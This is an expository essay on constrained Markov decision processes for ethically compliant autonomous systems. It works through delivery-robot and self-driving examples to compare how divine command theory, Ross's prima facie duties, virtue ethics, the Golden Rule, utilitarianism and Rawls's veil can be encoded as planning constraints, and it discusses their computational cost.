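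A fixed policy, which never randomises, can still do much worse than one that does. With a tolerance of 2.89, just short of the 2.9 that both shortcuts need, the best policy takes the first shortcut in 995 runs out of 1,000 and has a value of −2.92. The best fixed policy has to detour on block 1 every time, which lowers its value to −6.9. According to *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, the loss from using a fixed policy can be as large as the difference in value between the best policy and the worst.

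### Whether an ethical agent should toss coins

The post nonetheless defends fixed policies because, as mentioned earlier, random decisions are hard to account for, and it gives autonomous driving as an example. Reproducing a random decision is easier than giving a reason for it, since engineers can generate the random numbers in a controlled way and replay them later. In the driving experiments, the car that randomises sometimes exceeds the speed limit on the first road when few people are about, because its tolerance allows it. A pedestrian it hit could learn exactly which random number made it speed and still feel that nobody had given a reason.

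On the other hand, the coin doesn't raise the total disturbance above what the tolerance already permits. If it is acceptable for the robot to disturb block 1 on half of its runs, it is hard to see why a coin is a worse way of picking those runs than a timetable. But a timetable, with the shortcut on even dates and the detour on odd ones, has the same average over a long period, and residents can plan around it. The developer would have to include the date in the state and apply the limit to an average over days, but I think a policy that people can predict is worth that small amount of extra work.

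The robot's coin flip does not share the burden fairly between the blocks, although a lottery can be used that way. The robot takes the shortcut at block 2 every time and at block 1 half the time, because disturbing block 2 saves more time per unit of penalty. The programme randomises at the block where the allowance runs out. If the residents want equal treatment, the moral principle needs a further constraint that requires it.

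Whether a randomised policy is acceptable depends largely on what the penalty measures. Most people would tolerate a one-in-two chance of some noise outside their window, but not a policy that commits a serious wrong with a probability of 0.01, however small that makes the average. The developer should forbid serious wrongs outright, and forbidding particular actions never makes it necessary to randomise. Removing actions from an MDP leaves another MDP, as long as every state keeps at least one permitted action, and every MDP has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise. The need to randomise therefore comes from limits on totals, which suit the kinds of harm for which randomising is least objectionable.

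### Why the starting point changes the policy

The start distribution matters under a limit because all runs share one allowance. What the robot should do on block 1 therefore depends on how many runs start elsewhere and how much of the allowance they use.

Suppose a share β of runs begins on block 1 and the rest on block 2, with a tolerance of 1.9. The flow equations put the occupancy of block 1 at β and that of block 2 at 1 − 0.1β. The second shortcut is still the better use of the allowance, so the robot always takes it, and takes the first one with probability

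$$p = \frac{0.9 + 0.1\beta}{2\beta}$$

or with certainty if this exceeds 1. If every run begins on block 1, p is 0.5. If nine in ten do, it is 0.55, and if half do, it is 0.95. Once fewer than about 47% of runs begin on block 1, the robot always takes both shortcuts.

Suppose the company keeps all its existing deliveries and adds an equal number that begin on block 2. The robot's probability of cutting through block 1 on an existing delivery then rises from 0.5 to 0.95, so the residents there put up with nearly twice as much disturbance, although the new deliveries don't pass their doors. The average penalty per run stays at 1.9 because each new run incurs a penalty of only 1, which leaves the other 0.9 for an existing run. A developer can prevent this by giving each block its own limit, or by limiting the total penalty per day instead of the average per run.

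### Why fixed policies are hard to find

Restricting the search to fixed policies makes the problem much harder, even though there are only finitely many of them. Checking whether some fixed policy satisfies a set of limits is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody knows how to solve any NP-hard problem in polynomial time, meaning a running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

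The proof in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows that anyone who could do this check quickly could also quickly decide whether a town with one-way streets has a route that passes through every junction exactly once and returns to its start. Such a route is called a Hamiltonian cycle, and deciding whether one exists is a standard hard problem in NP.

The puzzle becomes a planning problem if each junction is a state and each street out of it is an action. A fixed policy chooses one exit from each junction. One junction is the depot, and the agent earns a reward of 1 each time it leaves the depot, with a discount factor of 0.5. If the town has four junctions and the policy follows a Hamiltonian cycle, the agent leaves the depot every four steps, so the policy's value is 1 + 1/16 + 1/256 + … = 16/15. A loop of three junctions gives 8/7, and a route that never returns to the depot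 gives 1.

Requiring the value to be exactly 16/15 takes two limits, one from above and one from below. A fixed policy that meets both must return to the depot every four steps. It cannot pass any other junction twice between returns, because it would take the same exit the second time and repeat the same loop without reaching the depot. It therefore visits all four junctions on each round, so a fixed policy can meet both limits only if the town has a Hamiltonian cycle.

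The argument fails for random policies. An agent that mixes a loop of three with a route that never returns can also have a value of 16/15, so we can't infer anything about the streets from that value. If randomness is allowed, we only need to check whether the linear programme has a solution.

With a single limit, checking whether any fixed policy passes is also easy. One solves an ordinary MDP to find the policy with the lowest expected penalty, then compares that penalty with the tolerance. Finding the *best* fixed policy remains hard. Suppose a delivery robot has 30 blocks to cross, each with its own shortcut. Choosing which shortcuts to take within one tolerance is a version of the knapsack problem, which is also NP-hard and involves packing the most valuable set of items into a bag of limited capacity. The robot has more than a billion fixed policies, but the linear programme for random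 policies has only 61 unknowns, two for each block and one for the goal. One can solve it by hand as before, taking the shortcuts in order of gain per unit of penalty until the tolerance is used up.

These results concern the worst case, which looks less bad for NP-hard problems than it did. Many computer scientists used to assume that 3-SAT, a standard problem in NP about satisfying logical conditions, needs exponential time. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced in October 2026 that this assumption, called the Exponential Time Hypothesis, is false. But a method can be faster than exponential time and still much slower than polynomial time. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for 3-SAT, so finding fixed policies remains harder in theory than finding random ones.

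Discounting penalties differently from rewards can also make the problem hard. Someone might argue that disturbing people on block 2 is just as bad if it happens a step later, so penalties should not be discounted at all. This changes little for the delivery robot, since it always reaches block 2 at step 1. But in general, a second discount factor needs a second set of occupancies, and both sets must come from the same policy. That requirement sets one ratio equal to another, which is not linear. The post cites Eugene Feinberg's 2000 proof that checking whether any policy satisfies the limits is NP-hard when a problem with m states has 2m − 1 constraints with different discount factors.

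### What it costs to solve the programme

If the moral principle is linear and random policies are acceptable, the optimal moral policy is the solution of a linear programme, which computers can solve efficiently. The first algorithm with a polynomial guarantee was Leonid Khachiyan's ellipsoid method of 1979. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that this guarantee is "weakly" polynomial, meaning that the limit on the number of arithmetic steps grows with the number of bits needed to write down the data. For an ECAS, replacing a penalty of 2 with one of 2.000137 could therefore raise the limit, even if the number of states and actions stays the same.

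The number of steps a strongly polynomial algorithm can take has a limit that depends only on the number of unknowns and constraints. Stephen Smale included finding such an algorithm for linear programming in his 1998 list of mathematical problems for the next century. On 20 October 2026, *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* (Dadush, Koh and colleagues, 2026) still described this as an outstanding open question. Five weeks later, OpenAI released an algorithm that settles it. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) describes this and other AI results as big progress on linear programming.

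The algorithm covers every ECAS with a linear moral principle, whatever the number of limits. It is less of an advance for ordinary discounted MDPs, which Dadush and colleagues list among the classes that already had strongly polynomial methods. *The simplex method is strongly polynomial for deterministic Markov decision processes* (2012) had also covered problems in which every move is certain. One of the known arguments requires that a fixed policy's nonzero occupancies are never very small. In the robot's case they are 1, 0.9 and 8.1. Adding a limit removes this guarantee. With a tolerance of 0.900002, the best policy has an occupancy of 0.000001 for the first shortcut, and a slightly different tolerance could make it arbitrarily small.

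A developer is unlikely to notice the difference. Engineers have used the simplex method since the 1940s, and Huiberts, who works on its theory, says in Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way to Optimize* (2025), "It has always run fast, and nobody's seen it not be fast." The method walks from corner to corner along the edges of the region of possible solutions. OpenAI's November release also included a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a reasonably short walk always exists between any two corners. According to Huiberts, this rules out a theoretical guarantee of polynomial running time for any version of the method that visits only exact corners.

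Huiberts considers the practical relevance limited. The smallest region in the construction has 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions, and real software doesn't keep to exact corners. For example, it makes tiny changes to the limits, and she and her colleagues had already shown that simplex methods with such changes run in polynomial time. For an ordinary MDP, the walks are short anyway, because changing the action in one state at a time can turn any fixed policy into any other.

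Solvers also round numbers, so a solver may return a policy with an expected penalty of 1.9000001 when the tolerance is 1.9. That policy is immoral under the moral principle. A developer can avoid this by giving the solver a slightly lower tolerance than the true one.

None of these algorithms reduces the number of states, which is usually what makes a planning problem too large. In the driving experiments, the car observes how many pedestrians are on a road only after turning onto it, so each state has to record the traffic on one road at most. If the car knew in advance whether traffic was light or heavy on each of 30 roads, every location would need more than a billion states, one for each combination. Even a strongly polynomial algorithm takes time polynomial in the number of states. Ethical contexts tend to add states, because the states also have to record morally relevant facts, such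 as whether the robot has already disturbed someone today.

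## Three ethical theories written as constraints

Svegliato and colleagues wrote moral principles for three theories: divine command theory, prima facie duties and virtue ethics. All three fit the linear programme from the previous section. The paper calls them simplified examples that make each theory tractable but may miss some of its nuances, and it encourages others to write more faithful ones. Nashed and colleagues later described a moral principle as only roughly based on an ethical theory. Omissions alone are therefore not a fair criticism, but a developer needs to know what they are. Some of the printed formulas also need correcting to work as intended.

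Two of the frameworks attach the ethics to states instead of actions, so the delivery robot needs a slightly larger model. We split block 2 into two states, one for a robot that took the detour on block 1 and one for a robot that disturbed people there. We also add a state for having just reached the goal by the second shortcut. The robot moves from this state to the ordinary goal one step later, so that it doesn't incur the penalty again at every step it waits. The model now has five states and three actions: shortcut, detour and wait. The values and penalties of the robot's policies stay the same.

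### Divine command theory as a list of forbidden states

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Command Theory* defines the theory roughly as the view that morality depends on God and that moral obligation consists in obeying God's commands.

The ethical context is a set F of forbidden states, and the moral principle is

$$\rho_F(\pi) = \bigwedge_{s \in S,\, f \in F} \big(T(s, \pi(s), f) = 0\big).$$

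The large ∧ means "and", so the condition must hold for every state s and every forbidden state f. A policy is moral if the action it chooses in each state has no chance at all of leading to a forbidden state. The constraint on occupancies is

$$T(s,a,f)\,\mu(s,a) = 0 \quad \text{for every } s, a, f,$$

which means that either the action cannot lead to f or the agent never takes it. Checking this takes at most 2|S||A||F| computations, because each combination needs one multiplication and one comparison. The count covers only the work of judging a given policy. Finding the best policy takes more.

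If we forbid both states that record a disturbance, the robot has to detour twice, for a value of −11.4. The check takes at most 2 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 60 computations. If we forbid only the state that records a disturbance on block 1, the robot detours there and takes the second shortcut, for a value of −6.9.

The principle applies to every state, but the constraint has no effect in states the agent never visits. In the earlier example of the lane that ends at a playground, every move from the end of the lane breaks the rule. No policy is moral under the principle, even one that never goes near the lane, because every policy has to choose some action for the end of the lane. The robot can satisfy the constraint just by staying out of the lane.

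Another example comes with Morality.js, the open-source JavaScript library that the authors wrote and used for their experiments. The sample program on its npm page, *morality*, creates an agent and an ethical theory as separate objects and passes both to a solver. (The sample declares the name "ethics" twice, so a user has to rename one of them before it will run.) The agent moves on a grid of three rows and five columns, with a wall in the top middle and the goal in the bottom right corner. The theory is divine command theory, with squares 0, 4 and 10 forbidden. These are the other three corners if the squares are numbered along the rows from 0.

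If this agent sometimes slips sideways, like the robot that Svegliato and colleagues demonstrated in 2020, every move from the leftmost square of the middle row might end in a forbidden corner, because the square lies between two of them. So no policy satisfies the principle, wherever the agent starts. The constraint is less strict, and an agent that starts in the second column can satisfy it by always heading right, pushing against the wall until a slip takes it down to the open bottom row.

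The constraint is the more sensible of the two, since a lane that nobody needs to enter shouldn't make every policy immoral. But it doesn't restrict behaviour in unvisited states, so a better principle would apply in every state from which the agent can still avoid the forbidden ones.

Requiring zero chance is also very strict. A real car always has some small chance of hitting somebody, so a car that must never risk this cannot drive. The framework works only if somebody decides which of these small chances to round down to zero in the model.

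The encoding leaves out God, whose authority is what makes everyday obligations, such as not stealing, binding in the common version of the theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theological Voluntarism* (2002). The philosopher Robert Adams argues that obligation is essentially social and involves one person making a demand of another. In an ECAS, the developer writes the list, and the mathematics would be the same if the list came from scripture, a traffic code or a legal department. The encyclopedia also points out that an atheist can accept the theory, just as someone can believe that privates ought to obey lieutenants in an army that has no lieutenants. Such an atheist would have to leave F empty, which would make every policy moral.

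This leaves an absolute prohibition, which many other moral theories also contain. F is a restrictive way to list prohibitions because it contains states an agent might end up in, whereas religious commandments mostly concern kinds of action. *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* (2020) encodes the Christian version of the theory as a set of principles that each make a kind of action good or bad. It sums up the first four commandments as "blasphemy is wrong" and omits the last one because it prohibits a desire. An ECAS could forbid stealing only if its states recorded that the agent had stolen something. A command to do something, such as helping a stranger, would need a state for having failed to do it.

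### Prima facie duties as penalties with a tolerance

Ross (1930) argued in *What Makes Right Acts Right?* that we have several basic duties, such as keeping promises and not injuring others. Each duty counts for or against an act without settling whether the act is right. He called these duties "prima facie" and held that when they conflict, our actual duty is to fulfil the most pressing one in the circumstances.

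The ethical context consists of a set of duties Δ, a penalty φ(δ, s) for neglecting duty δ in state s, and a tolerance τ. The moral principle is

$$\rho_\Delta(\pi) = \Big(\sum_{s} d(s)\, J^\pi(s) \le \tau\Big), \qquad J^\pi(s) = \sum_{s'} T(s,\pi(s),s')\Big[\sum_{\delta \in \Delta_{s'}} \phi(\delta,s') + J^\pi(s')\Big],$$

where Δ with the subscript s′ is the set of duties the agent neglects in state s′. J is the total penalty the agent can expect from state s onwards, and the principle limits its average over the possible starting states. The constraint is

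$$\sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a) \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s') \sum_{\delta \in \Delta_{s'}} \phi(\delta,s') \le \tau,$$

which takes at most 3|S||A||S||Δ| + 1 computations to check. The robot has one duty, not to disturb people, so the limit is 3 × 5 × 3 × 5 × 1 + 1 = 226.

These two formulas give different totals because the occupancies are discounted and J is not. If the robot takes both shortcuts, J is 2 + 1 = 3, but the constraint gives 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9. With a tolerance of 2.95, the solver would return this policy even though it is immoral under the principle. The gap grows with the length of the run. A robot that goes round a city forever and incurs a penalty of 1 at every step has an infinite J but a discounted penalty of only 10. The equation for J also reduces to J = J at the goal, so one has to add that J is 0 there. The 2020 paper by Svegliato and colleagues has the same mismatch between an undiscounted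 J and discounted occupancies.

The simplest repair is to put the discount factor γ in front of the last J in the definition. The totals then agree at 2.9, as they have in all the robot's tables so far. The drawback is that later harms count for less. A disturbance ten steps from now counts about a third as much as one now. A developer who finds this unacceptable, and whose task is sure to end, can leave both rewards and penalties undiscounted, and the totals then agree at 3. Discounting the rewards but not the penalties can make the problem much harder to solve, as explained in the previous section.

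Ross would have objected to the sum. He thought general principles of duty are self-evident, like axioms, but that there is "no principle by which we can draw the conclusion" that a particular act is right or wrong on the whole. He compared this judgement to deciding how beautiful a poem is, which we don't do by adding up its beauties. In *Deontological ethics*, McNaughton and Rawling (2011) write that Ross denied there is an algorithm for finding the most stringent duty.

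I think adding up the penalties loses less of Ross's theory than it seems to. Ross treats some duties as weightier than others, and different penalties can represent this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), for example, describes the duty not to harm as weightier than the duty to promote the general good. Penalties can also handle his best-known example, in which keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good and breaking it would produce 1,001 for somebody else. Ross thinks we should keep the promise and that only a much larger difference would justify breaking it. A penalty of 50 for breaking a promise gives that result. The penalty can vary with the state, so breaking a trivial promise can carry a smaller penalty than breaking a solemn one.

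But many of Ross's duties depend on past events, such as keeping promises, repairing wrongs and showing gratitude for favours, so the states would have to record every promise, wrong and favour.

Earlier programs relied less on fixed weights. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) describes three of them. W.D. follows several of Ross's duties. MedEthEx, which advises on biomedical dilemmas, and EthEl, which reminds patients to take their medication, are based on a related theory from medical ethics. All three use inductive logic programming, which infers general rules from examples. This fits Ross somewhat better, since he thought we come to know general duties by reflecting on particular cases.

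The tolerance departs further from Ross than the sum does. For him, only another duty can justify neglecting a duty, as when someone breaks an appointment to help the victims of an accident. McNaughton and Rawling note that, in his view, self-interest is never among the considerations. The delivery robot disturbs the people on block 2 just to save time, and the tolerance allows this as long as the total stays low enough.

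If the company promised the customer a quick delivery, keeping that promise is one of Ross's duties, so it belongs in Δ. Suppose that each detour neglects this duty, with a penalty of 1.5. The lowest possible total penalty is then 1.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.4, from detouring on block 1 and taking the shortcut on block 2. With a tolerance of 1.9, no policy is moral. Under Ross's theory, however, the robot would act rightly by fulfilling the more pressing duty on each block. According to the encyclopedia, the idea of a prima facie duty is crucial for avoiding situations in which an agent cannot help doing wrong. A fixed tolerance can bring those situations back. Setting the tolerance relative to the lowest achievable penalty would stay closer to the theory.

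### Virtue ethics as a list of exemplary behaviour

Svegliato and colleagues summarise virtue ethics as the view that the morality of an action depends on whether a virtuous person, acting in character, would do it in a similar situation. *Have a break from making decisions, have a MARS* (2021) describes Aristotle's version, in which a virtue is a disposition to behave rightly that lies between deficiency and excess, and people acquire practical wisdom through habit and practice.

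The ethical context is a set M of "moral trajectories", which are records of what an exemplary agent did: a state, the action taken there, the next state, and so on. The moral principle is

$$\rho_M(\pi) = \bigwedge_{s \in S} \alpha(s, \pi(s)),$$

where α(s, a) is true if some trajectory in M includes taking action a in state s. The constraint is

$$\mu(s,a) \le [\alpha(s,a)] \quad \text{for every } s, a,$$

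where the square brackets turn "true" into 1 and "false" into 0. Checking it takes at most |S||A|(1 + 3L|M|) computations, where L is the maximum length of a trajectory.

Since this framework lists actions, it works with the robot's original three states. Suppose the exemplar is a considerate courier who detours on both blocks. The constraint correctly sets the occupancy of both shortcuts to zero. But it also limits every other occupancy to 1, and waiting at the goal has an occupancy of 8.1 under every policy. The linear programme therefore has no solution, and even an exact imitation of the courier violates the constraint.

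The limit only needs to be high enough never to matter for approved actions. No occupancy can exceed 1/(1 − γ), so the repaired constraint is

$$\mu(s,a) \le \frac{[\alpha(s,a)]}{1-\gamma},$$

which allows the robot up to 10. Alternatively, one can scale the occupancies so that they add up to 1, and then the printed limit is correct. This may be how the slip arose.

The definition causes another problem at the goal. A trajectory ends in a state with no action after it, so the courier's record contains no approved action for the goal, not even waiting. The developer has to extend the record with "wait, goal". The record then has three actions, and the check takes at most 3 × 3 × (1 + 3 × 3 × 1) = 90 computations. Like the principle for forbidden states, this one applies to every state, so a single state that no exemplar visited makes every policy immoral. The constraint again avoids this,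 because it requires only that the agent never visit such states.

Checking one action at a time can also approve behaviour that no exemplar would accept. Suppose two couriers, Ann and Ben, each accept at most one disturbance per trip. Ann takes the shortcut on block 1 and detours on block 2, while Ben does the reverse. Between them they have taken every action, so the robot may take both shortcuts, which neither courier would do. The larger model with five states prevents this because it tracks whether the robot has already disturbed people, and neither courier took the second shortcut after doing so.

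Many philosophers take virtue ethics to be about the agent's character more than about particular actions. *The Virtuous Machine* (2018) argues for basing moral machines on virtue ethics, which it describes as centred on the actor and her dispositions rather than her judgements and actions. *Responsible Autonomy* (2017) makes the same contrast and adds that, in this tradition, regret is an appropriate response to a moral dilemma. A list of states and actions includes neither dispositions nor regret, but leaving them out may be reasonable because it is unclear whether a delivery robot could have either.

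The more serious problem for a working robot is that it can't use judgement in new situations. The theory refers to a *similar* situation, but α requires exactly the same state. If the city opens a quick new lane that disturbs nobody, a person who understood why the considerate courier took the detour would use the lane at once, but the robot can't because nobody in its records has done so. A learning method could extend the exemplars' behaviour to similar states, but it would need a way to tell which differences between situations matter morally, and this ability is much of what Aristotle meant by practical wisdom.

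### A self-driving car under the three theories

Svegliato and colleagues tried all three frameworks on a simulated car that drives across a city. The map has places such as a school, a train station and an office, connected by city streets, county roads and highways with speed limits of 25, 45 and 75 miles per hour. At each place, the car turns onto a road and sees whether pedestrian traffic is light (probability 0.8) or heavy (0.2). It then accelerates to a low speed (10 miles per hour below the limit), a normal speed (the limit) or a high speed (10 above it) and drives to the next place. The rewards depend only on time. A turn takes 5 seconds, accelerating by 10 miles per hour takes 2, and staying anywhere except the destination takes 120.

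For divine command theory, the forbidden states are "hazardous" ones, in which the car drives at high speed, and optionally "inconsiderate" ones, in which it drives at normal speed in heavy pedestrian traffic. The prima facie duties are smooth operation, which carries a low penalty for neglect, and careful operation, which carries a high one. The tolerance is 3, 6 or 9. For virtue ethics, the exemplars follow "cautious" trajectories, and optionally "proactive" ones, which avoid highways, the school and the college. The table compares the rules about speed.

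| Pedestrian traffic | Speed | Forbidden state? | Duty neglected | Cautious? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Low | No | Smooth operation | No |
| Light | Normal | No | None | Yes |
| Light | High | Hazardous | Careful operation | No |
| Heavy | Low | No | None | Yes |
| Heavy | Normal | Inconsiderate | Careful operation | No |
| Heavy | High | Hazardous | Careful operation | No |

The three theories lead to nearly the same driving here. The states in which the car neglects careful operation are exactly the hazardous and inconsiderate ones. When both kinds of state are forbidden, the fastest moral policy is to drive at normal speed in light traffic and at low speed in heavy traffic. A car that imitates the cautious trajectories does the same, and so would one with a tolerance of zero for neglected duties. The measured price of morality is identical for the forbidden-state car and the cautious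 car on all three trips in the experiment. The simulations therefore test whether the method can handle different kinds of constraint, but they provide little evidence about how the theories differ, because the developers built similar speed requirements into each one.

The table also shows that the two duties never conflict, although Ross's theory was designed for conflicts. In either kind of traffic, there is a speed that neglects neither duty. The car neglects a duty only when doing so saves time and the tolerance allows it. The car mentioned earlier that sometimes speeds on the first road has a tolerance of 9, and it also drives there at normal speed in heavy traffic.

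The penalties depend on pedestrian traffic but not on the type of road. Going 10 miles per hour over the limit saves about 41 seconds per mile on a city street but less than 6 on a highway, so if the penalty is the same for both, the planner will speed on a city street before it speeds on an equally long stretch of highway. Most people would prefer the opposite. The developer can correct this by making the penalty depend on the type of road, which the states already record.

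The results also suggest that the software didn't use the virtue constraint as printed. A trip along three roads takes nine steps, so waiting at the destination has an occupancy of γ⁹/(1 − γ), which is above 1 unless the discount factor is below about 0.82. With the robot's discount factor of 0.9, the occupancy would be 3.9. The printed limit would stop the cautious car from driving straight to its destination and staying there, yet this car had the same price of morality as the forbidden-state car, which has no such limit.

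The combination of cautious and proactive trajectories doesn't fit the formula either. An action counts as virtuous if it appears in any one trajectory, so adding trajectories to M can't rule out actions that were already permitted, and the price of morality can't rise. In the experiment, the price rose on every trip and the car took a longer route to avoid highways and crowded places, as one would expect if M contained only trajectories that were both cautious and proactive. A developer who follows the printed definition and adds proactive trajectories to make the car stricter will not restrict it any further.

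## Constraints that count the welfare of others

The frameworks in the previous section protect people indirectly, through forbidden states, penalties or records of good behaviour. The delivery robot's penalty of 2 on block 1 stands for the people there, but the model contains no people, so the robot plans the same way whether or not anyone is at home. To apply act utilitarianism or the Golden Rule, an agent must work out how an action affects each person, so it needs a model of those people.

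Nashed and colleagues start from the *moral community*, moral philosophy's term for everyone whose welfare an agent should take into account. Theories disagree about who belongs. Many utilitarians include all humans and many animals because they are sentient. Other theories include only those who can reason or take part in a social contract, and some philosophers have argued for including inanimate things. In an ECAS, the moral community is a set of agents. For some or all of these agents, a *moral community model* specifies the states each can be in and a value function, which measures how well the agent can expect to fare from each state.

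An ECAS is *inclusive* if it models every member of the community, *selective* if it models only some, and *exclusive* if it models none. Suppose the community consists of Mia, who lives on block 1, and Noah, who lives on block 2. A robot that models both is inclusive, and one that models only Mia is selective. The robot that adds up penalties of 2 and 1 is exclusive, as are all three frameworks in the previous section. An exclusive system can still treat people well, but its developer has to build their interests into the penalties or prohibitions.

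The paper also classifies agents by what their models contain. A *state-aware* agent represents the situations other people can be in. A *value-aware* agent also represents how good those situations are for those people, and a *transition-aware* agent represents how its actions might move people from one situation to another. The most complete option is to plan for everyone jointly, but this usually takes too much computation.

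### Predicting what an action does to someone

A transition-aware agent needs two functions for each person i. The *correspondence function* p_i(s, s_i) gives the probability that the person is in state s_i when the agent is in state s. The *impact function* f_i(s, s′, s_i, s_i′) gives the probability that the agent's move from s to s′ causes the person to move from s_i to s_i′. The agent uses them to calculate how well the person can expect to fare now and after an action a:

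$$\hat V_i(s) = \sum_{s_i} p_i(s,s_i)\,V_i(s_i),$$

$$\check V_i^{a}(s) = \sum_{s_i} p_i(s,s_i) \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s') \sum_{s_i'} f_i(s,s',s_i,s_i')\,V_i(s_i').$$

The second formula averages over where the person might be, where the action might take the agent, and what that move might do to the person.

For example, suppose Mia is at home 60% of the time when the robot reaches block 1, and the shortcut disturbs her only if she is there. Being disturbed has a value of −2 for her, and every other state has a value of 0. Her current expected value is 0. The shortcut lowers it to 0.6 × (−2) = −1.2, and the detour leaves it at 0.

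The impact function depends on the agent's state before and after a move but not on the action. In the robot's original model, the shortcut and the detour on block 1 both lead to block 2, so the function couldn't assign them different effects on Mia. The robot needs the five-state model from the previous section, which records whether the robot has just disturbed anyone.

Nashed and colleagues argue that transition awareness also helps with questions of responsibility, because investigators could inspect the model after an accident to see whether the system had represented the possible consequences of its action.

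### The Golden Rule and act utilitarianism

The Golden Rule holds that we should treat others as we would want them to treat us. The moral principle modelled on it limits how much any action may lower anyone's expected value:

$$\rho_G(\pi) = \bigwedge_{s} \bigwedge_{i} \Big( \hat V_i(s) - \check V_i^{\pi(s)}(s) \le \tau \Big).$$

The act-utilitarian principle requires each action to come within the tolerance τ of the best available total for the community:

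$$\rho_U(\pi) = \bigwedge_{s} \Big( \sum_i \check V_i^{\pi(s)}(s) \ge \max_{a} \sum_i \check V_i^{a}(s) - \tau \Big).$$

Both use the occupancy programme explained earlier, which the paper calls the "dual" form. The software checks every action in each state and sets the occupancy to zero for any action that breaks the principle. The solver then plans with the remaining actions.

The two principles differ when an action helps one person and harms another. Suppose the robot can ring a bell on block 2. The noise lowers Noah's welfare by 3, but a neighbour learns from it that her medicine has arrived, which raises her welfare by 10. With a tolerance of 1.9, the Golden Rule principle forbids ringing the bell because Noah loses more than 1.9. The utilitarian principle requires it because staying silent leaves total welfare 7 below the best available.

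The utilitarian principle compares an action with the other available actions, while the Golden Rule principle compares it with how people are faring now, so leaving someone in their current state never counts as harm under the Golden Rule principle. If another robot has already woken Noah, this one can keep him awake without breaking the rule, even though a detour would have let him go back to sleep.

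Neither principle adds up harm over time. Suppose Mia and Noah are always at home, and being disturbed has a value of −2 for her and −1 for him. With a tolerance of 2, both principles allow both shortcuts, as Arkin's governor did, and the total penalty is 2.9. A robot that passed Noah's house fifty times a day could disturb him every time, as long as he had calmed down in between. Limiting how much one person suffers over a day still requires a limit on the accumulated penalty, as in the framework for prima facie duties.

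### The veil of ignorance

John Rawls proposed that we should choose the rules of a just society as if we didn't know our own place in it. Nashed and colleagues model this by "veiling" some of the state factors, the variables that together make up a state. A policy is moral if the agent fares about as well as anyone else whose situation looks the same once the veiled factors are ignored:

$$\rho_V(\pi) = \bigwedge_{i} \bigwedge_{s} \bigwedge_{s_i} \Big( s \sim s_i \;\Rightarrow\; |V^\pi(s) - V_i(s_i)| \le \tau \Big),$$

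where s ∼ s_i means that the two states agree on every factor outside the veil. For a car in traffic, the veil might cover whether it has right of way. The value of being first in the lane with right of way would then have to be close to the value of being first in the other lane.

This is a doubtful reading of Rawls. He concluded that people behind the veil would accept inequality if it benefited the worst-off. A limit on differences forbids such inequality if it is large, and an agent can satisfy the limit by making itself worse off without helping anyone. *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri, 2024) stays closer to Rawls by using *maximin*, the principle of making the worst-off person as well off as possible. Its simulated agents gather berries and can throw them to each other. An agent receives an extra reward of 0.4 when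 its action improves the position of the worst-off agent, and loses 0.4 when it could have done so but didn't. The worst-off fared better in societies of these agents than in societies of ordinary learning agents, and overall welfare was also higher.

### Two lanes merging into one

Nashed and colleagues tested their three principles on a simulation of the merging lanes mentioned earlier, where a car with right of way can continue or let another car in. A state records whether a car is moving, its lane, its position in the queue, and how many cars in each lane have yet to merge. Every car loses 1 per time step until it merges, and cars already moving tend to merge sooner. The main experiment had up to two cars in each lane.

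The table shows which policies the software produced at different tolerances. In some states, a "mixed" policy lets the other car in, and in others it carries on.

| Principle | No solution | Always let in | Mixed | Always carry on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarian | never | below 1.80 | 1.80 to 3.80 | from 3.80 |
| Golden Rule | never | never | below 0.48 | from 0.48 |
| Golden Rule, with a risk of accidents | below 0.50 | never | never | from 0.50 |
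| Veil over lane | below 1.69 | never | never | from 1.69 |
| Veil over movement | below 1.50 | never | never | from 1.50 |
| Veil over both | below 1.78 | never | never | from 1.78 |

The utilitarian principle always has a solution, because it allows any action within a set tolerance of the best one for the community, including the best action itself. It also produces the most varied policies. At low tolerances it is stricter than the Golden Rule principle, which always leaves some states where the car need not give way. This may be because a car that stays stuck in its queue loses nothing under the Golden Rule formula.

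The paper describes the moral community as all the *other* vehicles nearby. If so, the deciding car's own passengers don't count in the utilitarian sum, although Bentham and Mill would have counted them equally with everyone else. The passengers' time matters only in the task's objective, which the car pursues after satisfying the principle. This makes the principle more self-sacrificing than act utilitarianism. A utilitarian driver hurrying to a hospital could rightly carry on in cases where this car, at a low tolerance, could not.

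Nashed and colleagues also replaced the correspondence functions, the impact functions or both with uninformative uniform distributions. Without useful correspondence functions, the utilitarian car followed a mixed policy up to a tolerance of 23.43, and the Golden Rule had no solution below a tolerance of 60. Without useful impact functions, the car could carry on under both principles at every tolerance, even zero. The utilitarian principle allows this because no action is worse for other people if every action has the same predicted effect on them.

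I think the second failure is more dangerous. A developer who gets no solution at a tolerance of 50 will notice that something is wrong. But if the impact functions are useless, the developer gets a policy that satisfies the moral principle but is the same one the car would have followed without any ethics.

### Why the veil never makes the car give way

The veil rows in the table go straight from no solution to the policy of always carrying on. The cause is the way the paper turns this principle into a constraint. Instead of the occupancy programme, it uses the "primal" form, whose unknowns are the values V_s of the states:

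$$\min_V \sum_s d(s)\,V_s \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_s \ge \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V_{s'}] \;\text{ for every } s, a.$$

Some authors swap the names "primal" and "dual". Each V_s must be at least as high as the return from any action in state s, with the next state valued at its own V. For the robot, the lowest numbers that satisfy this constraint are −1 on block 2 and −2.9 on block 1, which are the optimal values.

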